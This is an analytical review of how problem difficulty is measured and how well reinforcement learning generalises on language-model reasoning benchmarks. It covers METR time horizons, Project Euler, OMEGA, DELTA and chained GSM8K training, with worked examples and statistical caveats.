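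The training sets were also small. Each was a tenth of a test's questions, which is about 130 problems for GSM8K and about 76 for the smallest test. Five passes over so few examples may mainly change how a model writes its answers. Wrong answer keys are a further problem in the hardest bin. If the official answer is wrong, nearly every good model will "fail" the question, so it will look very difficult in the statistics, and models trained on it will learn the mistake. The fading with distance is still probably real, since it appears across several tests and models, but its size could be quite different with more and cleaner data.

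Which definition of difficulty matters depends on the purpose. When reliable human answers are scarce, the question is whether training on questions people can answer carries over to questions they can't, so difficulty should be defined by what people find hard. Difficulty for the model matters when the goal is to have it solve problems it currently fails. Frontier problems are usually hard for both people and models, and neither study included any.

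### Steps in the solution

Kordi and colleagues also compared their estimates of difficulty for models with properties that a generator might control, such as the number of reasoning steps. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, models tended to find problems with more steps harder (a rank correlation of 0.49). The number of steps barely predicted difficulty on MATH, a collection of competition problems (−0.08).

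Even a correlation of 0.49 means that the number of steps would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the difficulty ranking (0.49² ≈ 0.24). Answer length did no better as a general measure. Its correlation with difficulty was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, where models did somewhat worse on questions with short answers.

School problems may be hard because they chain together familiar operations, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, while competition problems may be hard because the solver has to find an approach. This would match the difference between Tasks A and B in the invented example at the start. There are also two more mundane explanations.

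One possible explanation is restricted range, because the leaderboard used only level 5 of MATH, the hardest of its five levels. The number of steps might well distinguish a level 1 problem from a level 5 problem but not predict difficulty within level 5, much as height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players. If the correlation over all five levels were 0.5, and level 5 had half the spread in difficulty of the full set, the standard correction for restricted range would give a correlation of about 0.28 within level 5.

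The other is noise in the step counts. GSM8K solutions list one calculation after another, so their steps are easy to count. MATH solutions are ordinary mathematical prose, in which a single line might contain a trivial simplification or the key idea. If half the variation in the counts were noise, the 0.28 would fall further, to about 0.20.

These illustrative figures suggest that restricted range and noise could explain much of the drop, but not all of it. With 1,324 problems, a true correlation of 0.20 would be very unlikely to show up as −0.08. The positive result for answer length on the same problems further complicates the explanation. Longer answers may reflect more involved problems, or an automatic marker may reject long expressions more often. Steps seem to be a moderate guide to difficulty where the method is familiar, but their value for harder mathematics is unproven.

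### How long it takes a person

The time a skilled person needs predicts models' success much better, at least on software tasks. Since 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has used this to express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a professional needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of about four minutes. The calculation is very close to the Rasch formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability.

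Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time people need for a task stands in for its difficulty for models. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of 228 tasks from METR's results for 26 models, then compared those estimates with human time. Their rule of thumb was that human time should account for at least half of the variation in difficulty, a correlation of about 0.71. They judge the relation strong over the whole set. Their difficulty estimates use human time as a starting point, which probably makes the fit look a little better than it is, but they also draw on every model's successes and failures.

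Tasks that took people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between human time and difficulty for models may not hold beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take people about 30 hours. This matters for research problems, which can take people years.

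The human times are uncertain. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, averaged the successful attempts, and used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks where this didn't work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but that their doubling rate changes by less than 10% under every alternative tried. The rate doesn't depend much on human time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities on a suitably stretched scale, without converting them into minutes, their graph was almost identical to METR's.

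Human solving time is probably a better measure of difficulty than the number of steps because it includes the time people spend stuck. The matchstick equations all had one-move solutions, so they would be equally hard by step count, but some took people far longer than others. The time spent stuck also makes solving time hard to build into a problem generator, since a program can add a step but can't directly set how long an expert will take to think of it.

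### Tasks that are harder to mark

METR's tasks came with instructions and a program that could score the result. On some other kinds of work, the time a task takes humans is less closely related to models' success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation on questions about videos, and a 2026 study in which human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

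METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's original graph showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

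Newsroom America also reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation doesn't necessarily take a person longer than a large programming task, so task length probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Training may explain part of it, since developers can apply reinforcement learning with checkable rewards much more easily to code than to judgments about what is worth measuring.

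A similar gap appears in figures from inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes this to real work being messier than a benchmark. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they compare an extrapolation with company data on different tasks, but the choice of method can't easily explain a factor of 30 or more. Human completion time can rank tasks by difficulty quite well within one set and still be a poor predictor of how models perform on another.

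### Fifty problems from Project Euler

Mathematics offers a closer comparison with frontier problems. The website Project Euler publishes problems that require both a mathematical idea and a computer program, and records how soon after publication people solve each one. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, matched the times for 50 recent problems with 3,840 attempts by AI systems. They averaged the five fastest human times, because slower solvers may simply have started later.

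Models again succeeded less often on problems that took people longer. GPT-5.4, the best model in the April 2026 data, had a time horizon of 4.3 hours, but this figure is rough because only three or four of the problems took people longer than that.

Holmes and Schmitt also tested the idea that a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour a problem takes a human. If it solves half of the four-hour problems, it should solve a quarter of the eight-hour ones. The same arithmetic applies to a long chain of steps. The curve this predicts fitted well, typically explaining about 92% of the variation in average success rates when the problems were sorted by human time into six groups for each model. Averaging over a group removes most of the differences between individual problems, so human time would predict success on any one problem less well.

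Holmes and Schmitt are rightly cautious about concluding that the problems are hard because their solutions are long. They point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical reduction, after which there is little left to get wrong. The same curve could appear if models are less likely to find the ideas that take people longer to find. The shape of the curve doesn't identify the cause, as with the sudden drops on Tower of Hanoi.

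Holmes and Schmitt counted the tokens a model wrote for each correct answer, including those in failed attempts. For 20 of 25 systems, this count grew more slowly with difficulty than the work a person needed. For GPT-5.4, a problem that took people twice as long needed only about 1.6 times as many tokens. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested the opposite, that a machine's work grows faster with difficulty than a person's.

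This calculation includes only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so it describes effort on problems the model can solve. Holmes and Schmitt suggest one possible explanation, which is that the human times mix thinking with programming. In their example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes sooner even though it takes longer to think, which is the part that resembles research. Human time is therefore also an imperfect measure of missing ideas, since a laborious problem can take as long as a deep one.

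### Easy for people and hard for models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so some of the difficulty is specific to those models, as with the photographs in ImageNet-A.

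The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The weakest model scored 18.6% on the same measure. Nearly all the models could answer at least one version of almost every question, but not consistently.

People can answer these questions in a few seconds, so judging by human time, a model with a time horizon of many hours would be expected to almost never miss one. Chain length doesn't predict the errors either, because counting mugs takes only a few steps. Across the 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. More reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text, which is what we would expect if the model had misread the picture before it started to reason.

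## Larger instances, combined skills and new strategies: the OMEGA and DELTA benchmarks

Exam questions differ both in length and in the ideas they require, so it is hard to tell which of the two made a model fail. A program that generates problems can separate them by producing some test problems that are only larger than the training problems, and others on which the method learned in training does not work. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) presents a mathematics benchmark built this way. Three months later, some of the same researchers released DELTA, a programming benchmark with the same structure. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) uses DELTA to test whether training can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve at all before.

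### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Both benchmarks borrow their categories from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), Boden describes three ways to produce new ideas. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The second is to explore a conceptual space, meaning a style of thinking with its own rules, such as tonal music. A composer explores that space by writing another piece in C major. The third and most radical is to transform the space by changing its rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible, as when a composer gives up keys altogether. Boden argued in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that AI can model all three.

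OMEGA has a test for each:

- For exploration, a model trains on small problems of one type and then faces larger ones.
- For combination, it trains on two skills separately and then faces problems that need both.
- For transformation, it trains on problems that a familiar method solves. It then faces new-strategy problems, which look similar but on which that method fails or becomes impractical.

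These tests are all less demanding than Boden's descriptions. For example, working out the same quantity for longer numbers is hardly creative. The gap is widest for transformation. *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay published by the National Humanities Center, limits the deepest creativity to thoughts that someone's existing conceptual spaces had made impossible. In OMEGA, a strategy counts as new if it is missing from the thousand or so problems used in the experiment, even though the model may have seen it many times in its original training text.

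### A quintic equation

One of OMEGA's training problems is −36x<sup>3</sup> + 272x<sup>2</sup> − 412x − 240 = 0. The familiar method uses the rule that any rational solution, written as a fraction in lowest terms, has a numerator that divides 240 and a denominator that divides 36. Trying these candidates soon gives x = 3, and dividing by x − 3 leaves a quadratic with solutions 5 and −4/9.

The matching new-strategy problem is x<sup>5</sup> + 10x<sup>3</sup> + 20x − 4 = 0. Here the rule allows only ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. The left side always rises as x grows, so there is exactly one real solution, and it lies between 0 and 1. The way to find it exactly is to substitute x = t − 2/t:

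1. Multiplying out gives x<sup>3</sup> = t<sup>3</sup> − 6t + 12/t − 8/t<sup>3</sup> and x<sup>5</sup> = t<sup>5</sup> − 10t<sup>3</sup> + 40t − 80/t + 80/t<sup>3</sup> − 32/t<sup>5</sup>.
2. In the sum x<sup>5</sup> + 10x<sup>3</sup> + 20x, everything cancels except t<sup>5</sup> − 32/t<sup>5</sup>.
3. The equation is now t<sup>5</sup> − 32/t<sup>5</sup> = 4. Writing u for t<sup>5</sup> turns it into u<sup>2</sup> − 4u − 32 = 0, or (u − 8)(u + 4) = 0.
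4. Taking u = 8 gives t = 2<sup>3/5</sup>, so x = 2<sup>3/5</sup> − 2<sup>2/5</sup>, which is about 0.196. Taking u = −4 gives the same x.

The OMEGA paper describes the result as a quadratic in t<sup>2</sup>, but it is a quadratic in t<sup>5</sup>.

The working is a few lines of school algebra, and the hard part is thinking of the substitution x = t − 2/t. The problem resembles the matchstick equation III = III + III in this respect, and it has the same weakness as a test, because the idea is new to a solver only once. The expression x<sup>5</sup> − 5ax<sup>3</sup> + 5a<sup>2</sup>x simplifies in the same way for every value of a, with the substitution x = t + a/t. A program can therefore produce any number of these equations, but a model that had practised on a few would already know the method for the rest.

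### Problems that need less of a new idea

OMEGA's seven new-strategy settings vary in how much they require of the model. In one, the model practises finding the rank of a matrix, which is the number of rows left after removing any that can be built from the others. The familiar method is to simplify the matrix row by row. The test matrices follow a pattern, such as a checkerboard of ones and zeros of any size. A checkerboard has only two different rows, so its rank is 2, and anyone who notices this can skip the row-by-row work.

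In other settings, the familiar method still works. The model practises integrating polynomials by multiplying out the brackets and integrating each term. The test problem is to integrate (1 + x + x<sup>2</sup> + x<sup>3</sup> + x<sup>4</sup>)(1 − x + x<sup>2</sup> − x<sup>3</sup> + x<sup>4</sup>). The intended insight is that all the odd powers cancel, but multiplying out the brackets as usual also cancels them. Another problem is to count the routes across a 10-by-10 grid in which a wall leaves only one gap. The insight gives the answer, 10, almost at once, but adding up the routes cell by cell gives the same answer.

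The benchmark is also less artificial than its design suggests. One published new-strategy example, about the intersections of two complicated wave-like graphs, is a slightly reworded question from the 2024 AIME, and so are at least two of the combined-skill examples. People wrote these questions for a competition, so they are probably good tests of ideas, but models may have seen the solutions.

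### What training improved

Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote 40 generators covering arithmetic, algebra, counting problems, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator has a difficulty parameter, such as the number of digits or the size of a grid, with five main levels. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Each training set had about 1,000 problems, usually from levels 1 and 2. The training sets for combined skills had 500 problems for each of two skills and none that needed both.

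The table gives some of the results. The logic puzzles give clues about who lives in which house. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both.

| Training problems | Test problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic grids, levels 1–2 | Levels 1–2 | 30% | 91% |
| Logic grids, levels 1–2 | Level 3 | 30% | 83% |
| Geometry, levels 1–2 | Levels 1–2 | under 15% | 31 points higher |
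| Geometry, levels 1–2 | Level 3 | under 15% | 8 points higher |
| Greatest common divisors, levels 1–2 | Level 3 | 6% | 10% |
| Greatest common divisors, levels 1–4 | Level 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Ranks of ordinary matrices | Ranks of patterned matrices | 70% | 40% |

*OMEGA*, Dziri's (2025) summary for the research institute Ai2, reports average gains of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 points on moderately harder ones, so roughly half of the gain carried over to larger instances. But these were only one level larger, and the results on greatest common divisor problems suggest that the gains may not extend far. At level 5, these problems use numbers of at least 25 digits. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after division, and two 25-digit numbers need about 50 divisions on average. The calculation is long but requires nothing new,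 and training did not help with it at all.

Training on separate skills mostly did not help models combine them. In the conference version of *OMEGA*, accuracy rose from 13% to 69% on problems about rotated polygons and from 6% to 16% on problems about patterns in strings of letters, but gains on combined problems were typically under 6 points. For example, a model trained on whole-number divisors and on the roots of polynomials did no better at finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In one such problem, the greatest common divisor of x<sup>5</sup> + x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − 1 = (x<sup>2</sup> + 1)(x<sup>3</sup> − 1) and x<sup>4</sup> − 3x<sup>2</sup> − 4 = (x<sup>2</sup> + 1)(x<sup>2</sup> − 4) is x<sup>2</sup> + 1.

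On new-strategy problems, the untrained model usually scored below 20%, and the trained one often scored zero. The only notable gain was 10 points, on a problem about a series of ever-larger circles. Sun, Hu and colleagues read the model's working and found that it still used the ordinary method, which was enough for the simpler versions.

Training raised accuracy on ordinary matrices by 56 points but lowered it on patterned ones from 70% to 40%. The model could already solve most of the patterned problems before training, and training on a thousand problems that could all be solved with one method seems to have made it worse at using others. This is similar to Ohlsson's account of insight, in which experience with one kind of problem restricts the solutions a person considers.

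Each of these settings had only 20 to 50 test problems, so the exact figures are uncertain. A fall from 70% to 40% is hard to dismiss, but a model with a true success rate of 10% could unsurprisingly get zero out of 20. Sun, Hu and colleagues reduced this problem somewhat by averaging over the last five measurements in training. Still, the scores can't reliably distinguish a model that never finds an idea from one that finds it in a few percent of attempts.

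Later results with repeated sampling suggest that the new-strategy category mixes very different problems. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether puzzle training helps with mathematics, gave another 7-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each of 100 problems from this category. The model solved 42 of them before that training, and another 34 went unsolved by every version of it, so only the other 24 could show whether training helped. The paper also gives the untrained model's score as 31%, which doesn't fit with the 42, but either figure means that many of the "new" strategies were already within reach of a small model.

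### Why larger instances were hard

Sun, Hu and colleagues also tested four of the leading reasoning models of early 2025 without further training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Their accuracy was near 100% on the smallest problems and fell towards zero as the problems got larger.

DeepSeek-R1's working on matrix ranks suggests that at least part of this failure came from giving up on the method, even though it looks like Task A in the invented example, where small errors accumulate over many steps. In the model's wrong answers, explicit calculation took up about 65% of the working at level 1 and less than 40% at level 7. Guesses about the answer, such as that the matrix might have some special property, replaced much of the calculation. The calculations it did carry out were more accurate at the higher levels.

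More attempts helped only up to a point. One task was to count the ways to put letters into identical boxes of given sizes. With up to 32 attempts per problem, the models solved nearly all the small versions and few or none of the level 6 versions. A short program solves a typical level 6 problem by keeping track of 36 intermediate situations, and Sun, Hu and colleagues estimate that writing out the whole search would take about 21,000 tokens, well within the models' limits. Repeated sampling can therefore fail on a problem that needs no idea new to mathematics. The models may still have failed to think of the efficient method, which makes it harder to treat "larger" and "new strategy" as separate categories.

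### From no successes to full marks

If every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. DELTA tests whether training can still teach a model to solve such problems. Its main example is based on Manufactoria, an online game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a small programming language to describe the factories, so a model could not have seen solutions written in it. A "puller" removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour. A "painter" adds a colour to the end.

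In one family of problems, called HAS, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0% at pass@128. As expected, it did not improve when it was rewarded only for programs that passed every test.

Sun, Cao and colleagues then trained it in two stages. In the first, they gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, when the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program. In the second, they rewarded only complete success. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to almost 100%. The final model reached 100% on the test problems.

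The number of attempts per training step helps explain the long wait. Each step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. With a success rate of one in a thousand, just over half of the steps would include at least one correct program to reinforce, so partial credit only had to raise the success rate from practically zero to something very small. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four operations on strings of letters. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After initial training on combinations, it was between 40% and 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%.

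DELTA's result is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable at what it already does occasionally. It is less clear whether the model discovered a new strategy. In a published answer from before training, it already proposed the right general approach to the blue-red-red-red problem, which is to use the program's current position to record how much of the sequence has appeared so far. But its program rejected a robot at the first wrong colour, so it would have rejected one whose tape read red-blue-red-red-red, which contains the sequence. The program also left out keywords that the language requires, so it probably would not have run. After training, the model wrote valid code that returned to an earlier position after a mismatch. In this example, training corrected the model's use of a textbook method in an unfamiliar language, but one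 example can't establish why all the other attempts failed.

The same training did not work on a family called PREPEND, where the factory must add colours to the *front* of the tape. Painters can add only to the end, so this takes a trick. For a tape of red and blue, one solution is to paint a yellow marker at the end, followed by the new colours, and then move the original colours one by one from the front to the end. When the yellow marker reaches the front, the program removes it, leaving the new colours at the front. This takes seven pullers and painters, one fewer than the trained model used for blue-red-red-red, so program length can't explain why one family was learnable and the other was not. The need for a trick is a plausible explanation, though keeping track of a changing tape may be harder in other ways too.

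### Bouncing balls

DELTA also repeats OMEGA's three tests with programs that predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as those with a rotating container, gravity or several balls. The trained model solved 70% to 85% of new basic problems, 50% to 75% of easy ones, 15% to 50% of medium ones, and less than 10% of hard ones. As in OMEGA, gains were smaller on problems further from the training levels.

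On combined skills, DELTA found the opposite of OMEGA. When a problem combined two features that the model had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity, its accuracy rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in programs because each can be a separate piece of code, while combining them in mathematics often requires a new line of reasoning. This seems right for many of OMEGA's examples. Counting the rectangles in a twelve-sided polygon supposedly combines rotating polygons with finding patterns in strings, but a solver first has to notice that the rectangles can be counted like string patterns. Noticing this arguably takes a new idea, so some of OMEGA's "combined" problems may belong in the category that requires new strategies.

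Scores on the new-strategy bouncing-ball problems stayed near zero. These problems had special starting conditions that made the ball repeat the same path forever, and the intended insight was to recognise the repetition. But a program that simulated every collision correctly would also give the right position, without using the repetition. The failures may therefore come from inaccurate simulation or an unfamiliar layout, so they are weaker evidence of a missing strategy than failure on the quintic equation would be.

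### Different kinds of difficulty or different distances

Sun, Hu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve but does not by itself produce creative leaps. Another explanation is that size and novelty matter only because they make a problem less like the training data. A slightly larger logic grid is much like the training problems, a 25-digit divisor problem is less like them, and a quintic that needs a substitution may be less like them still.

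Several results fit this explanation. Training failed on sufficiently large instances and on new strategies, and it succeeded on only some combinations of skills. Sun, Hu and colleagues also took the two combined-skill settings with the largest gains and replaced the skills used in training. With the original pairs, accuracy rose by 8 and 15 points. With one skill replaced, the change was between −1 and 5 points, and with both replaced, accuracy fell by 18 and 3 points. With so few test problems, some of these differences could be noise, but most are in the same direction.

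DELTA provides a cleaner comparison. Sun, Cao and colleagues prepared the model for HAS with practice problems instead of partial credit. They trained it on simpler Manufactoria problems and then on one of two intermediate families, which were about equally hard for models. One family involved matching patterns of colours, as HAS does, and the other involved reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them. The model went on to master HAS after the pattern problems, but its performance on HAS stayed low after the number problems. The result depended on how closely the practice problems resembled HAS, which could not be judged from their difficulty.

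Studies of much smaller models found similar results. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models similar to GPT-2 had to combine two facts that they had never seen combined. They scored near zero until the training data also presented each fact in the form it would take as the second step. They then eventually succeeded completely, even though the combinations in the test were still new to them. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen combinations rose when the training and test problems shared more of their underlying structure.

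But distance from the training data is a poor explanation unless someone measures it independently. If the model's failure is the only evidence that a problem is distant, no result could disprove the explanation. Even with a good measure, the two kinds of problem would still differ. Euclid's algorithm gives the right answer for 25-digit numbers if the model carries it out, so greater care or a calculator is enough, whereas the rule about fractions will never solve the quintic, however carefully the model applies it. And if distance were the only cause, we would expect no gain on the patterned matrices, not a loss of 30 points.

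Broader training might have produced better results on new strategies. In OMEGA's training sets the familiar method always worked, so the model never earned a reward for noticing that a method did not apply. A mixture of problems that required choosing between methods might have taught it to notice. The four reasoning models had much broader training and still struggled with the wave-like graphs and some of the polynomials, so narrow data is not the whole explanation. Those models are old, though, and AI systems have since solved open problems by finding new constructions. The near-zero scores come from a small model trained on a thousand similar problems, so they don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning.

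Giving the model the method could help separate the explanations. If the quintic is hard because the model is missing an idea, accuracy should rise sharply when the prompt includes the substitution x = t − 2/t. Including Euclid's algorithm with a 25-digit problem should help much less, just as giving models the procedure for Tower of Hanoi barely changed the size at which they failed. If both hints helped equally, or neither did, there would be less reason to treat size and novelty as different kinds of difficulty.

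## Training only on artificial problems, then testing on competition mathematics

In the OMEGA experiments, training on generated problems helped mainly with slightly larger problems of the same type. Two other experiments tested for a more useful kind of transfer, from constructed problems to questions that people wrote for mathematics competitions. Both showed some transfer, and their results are the strongest evidence from language models that success with artificial difficulty carries over to natural difficulty.

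### School problems in a chain

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, made long problems by joining short ones. They took word problems from GSM8K, replaced a number in each with the answer to the previous problem (sometimes after a simple calculation), and recomputed the correct answers. One of their examples has three links:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she earns $10.
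2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. She still needs $5.
3. James writes a letter with that number of pages, 5, to each of two friends twice a week. He writes 1,040 pages a year.

The model sees all the questions at once, without the answers, and in training it earns a reward only if the last number is correct. The difficulty depends on how many questions are chained together, and each one is still a school problem.

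Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has 3 billion parameters and solved 82.79% of single problems. If mistakes on different links were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of two-link chains (0.8279<sup>2</sup>). It actually solved 35.06%. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor to the usual calculation:

*s*<sub>*j*</sub> = *p* × σ<sub>*j*</sub> × *s*<sub>*j*−1</sub>

Here *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that everything is still correct after link *j*, and *p* is the probability of solving a single problem. σ<sub>*j*</sub> (sigma) is the model's reliability at whatever else link *j* requires, such as remembering which earlier answer to use. The calculation starts with *s*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and σ<sub>1</sub> = 1. If every σ were 1, errors would be independent, as in Task A in the invented example at the start. The result for two links implies that σ<sub>2</sub> was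 only about 0.51.

One of the untrained model's published attempts shows this kind of failure. The model correctly worked out that Peter had paid $20 for popsicles and ice cream. The next problem should have begun with Fred making 20 gallons of root beer, but the model divided 20 by 4 and started Fred with 5 gallons. After several more errors, it answered −20. The trained model kept track of the numbers correctly and got the right answer, 25.

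Sigma also includes effects that have little to do with keeping track. For example, substituting a previous answer can replace a convenient number with an awkward one, which makes the link itself harder. The published figures imply sigma values of about 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth links. These values show no clear trend, so they don't suggest that each extra link requires a new skill.

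Motwani and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, starting with single problems and adding one link at a time up to five. For comparison, they trained another copy on single problems only. The table shows the percentage of chains solved.

| Links | Expected if errors were independent | Untrained | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of up to five |
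|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 39.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 56.7 | 20.1 | 18.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 9.8 |

Training on chains improved accuracy on chains, while training on single problems hardly helped. Training on chains also helped a little on chains longer than any in training, raising accuracy on eight links from 0% to 2.2%. On chains of six to eight links, the trained model still outperformed the untrained one at pass@128, so training had done more than make occasional successes more frequent.

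Training on chains of at most two links produced around half of the final improvement on chains of three, four and five. This suggests that much of what the model learned was the general skill of using an earlier result correctly in a later problem.

### Learning long chains from short ones

The stages matter because, as in DELTA, training needs some early successes to reward. Motwani and colleagues gave the model 16 attempts at each training problem. The untrained model's success rate on five-link chains was 3.57%, so if all those chains were equally hard, it would solve about 44% of them at least once in 16 attempts. After training on chains of up to four links, its success rate on five-link chains was 9.23%, which would raise that share to about 79%. In Motwani and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for a useful training step grows exponentially with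 chain length if training uses only the longest chains, but roughly in proportion to chain length if the chains lengthen in stages.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer network. The input lists the links of two chains in no particular order, such as 7→3, 2→9 and 4→7, and gives a starting point. The network has to name the last point on the chain containing that starting point. It can write down intermediate points, but only the final answer earns a reward.

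If enough training examples start within a few steps of the end of the chain, the network learns in a reasonable time to follow the links one by one, and can then follow chains from any starting point. If every example starts far from the end, it learns almost nothing, even with training time exponential in the chain's length.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained the same 3-billion-parameter model that Motwani and colleagues used on systems of arithmetic equations, graded by how much reasoning they require. Training only on grade 15 led to 52.9% accuracy on new grade 15 systems. An equal mixture of grades 1 to 15 led to 96.2%, and a mixture of grades 1 to 10 led to 91.6%, even though all of its examples were easier than the test. Training only on very simple systems also failed, so the examples have to include some fairly hard ones.

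The two studies' results conflict on whether the order matters. Ran-Milo and colleagues mixed all the grades together and got excellent results. When Motwani and colleagues mixed chains of one to five links from the start, accuracy on two links fell to 12.7%, although their theory predicts only that mixing would be slower. The amount of training may explain the difference, but neither group tested the other's setup.

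The proof assumes that, before training, the network is already somewhat more likely to move forward along a link than backward. Reinforcement learning then strengthens a step the network can already take and repeats it more often. This is a good account of why a model trained on ten steps might manage fifteen, but it doesn't cover a problem like the quintic equation in OMEGA, where the crucial step has no shorter version to practise on.

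### How much two small exams can show

AIME problems are naturally difficult and much harder than anything in GSM8K. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on chained problems, then tested it on AIME and several other problem sets. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.10 | 6.88 | 10.52 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.77 | 2.71 | 3.02 |
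| MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems | 64.20 | 66.20 | 69.20 |
| GSM-Symbolic, a version with longer school problems | 43.08 | 47.60 | 52.00 |
| Propositional logic | 22.90 | 12.40 | 47.10 |

The paper emphasises that the AIME 2024 score doubled, but each of these exams has only 30 questions (*AIPO*, 2026). Researchers usually average over 32 attempts per question, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) explains that this is to reduce the variance that comes from such small tests.

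Averaging removes only part of the uncertainty. On AIME 2024, the scores correspond to 49 correct answers out of 960 before training, 66 after training on single problems and 101 after training on chains. The 960 attempts are not independent, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. This is especially likely here because Motwani and colleagues sampled the answers with very little randomness. A question that goes from never solved to always solved adds 3.3 points, so two such questions could account for the whole improvement from training on chains. The advantage over training on single problems is only slightly larger than the gain from one such question.

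The low starting score also makes the ratio look impressive. A rise from 5% to 10% doubles the score, but the model still fails nine times out of ten.

On AIME 2025, chain training produced 29 correct answers and ordinary training 26, nearly a tie. The difference between the two exams may be chance. It may also be that Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, had the older exam in its original training data, as Shojaee and colleagues suspected of other models. Further training could then have made the model better at recalling solutions, though Motwani and colleagues' results provide no direct evidence of that.

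The larger tests are more convincing. On MATH-500, the chain-trained model solved the equivalent of 15 more problems than the model trained on single problems, and it also did better on the longer school problems. The gain on propositional logic, which involves no school arithmetic, is far too large to come from chance on a few questions. Scores also rose on sentence reordering (from 9.6% to 18.8%) and on a test using documents of up to two million words (from 35.0% to 37.9%).

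Accuracy fell on some tasks, from 3.70% to 2.60% on a geometry task and from 76.2% to 74.9% on predicting the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. These drops are too small to count as evidence of harm. Still, the geometry result suggests that a model can get better at carrying numbers through a long calculation without getting better at every kind of mathematics.

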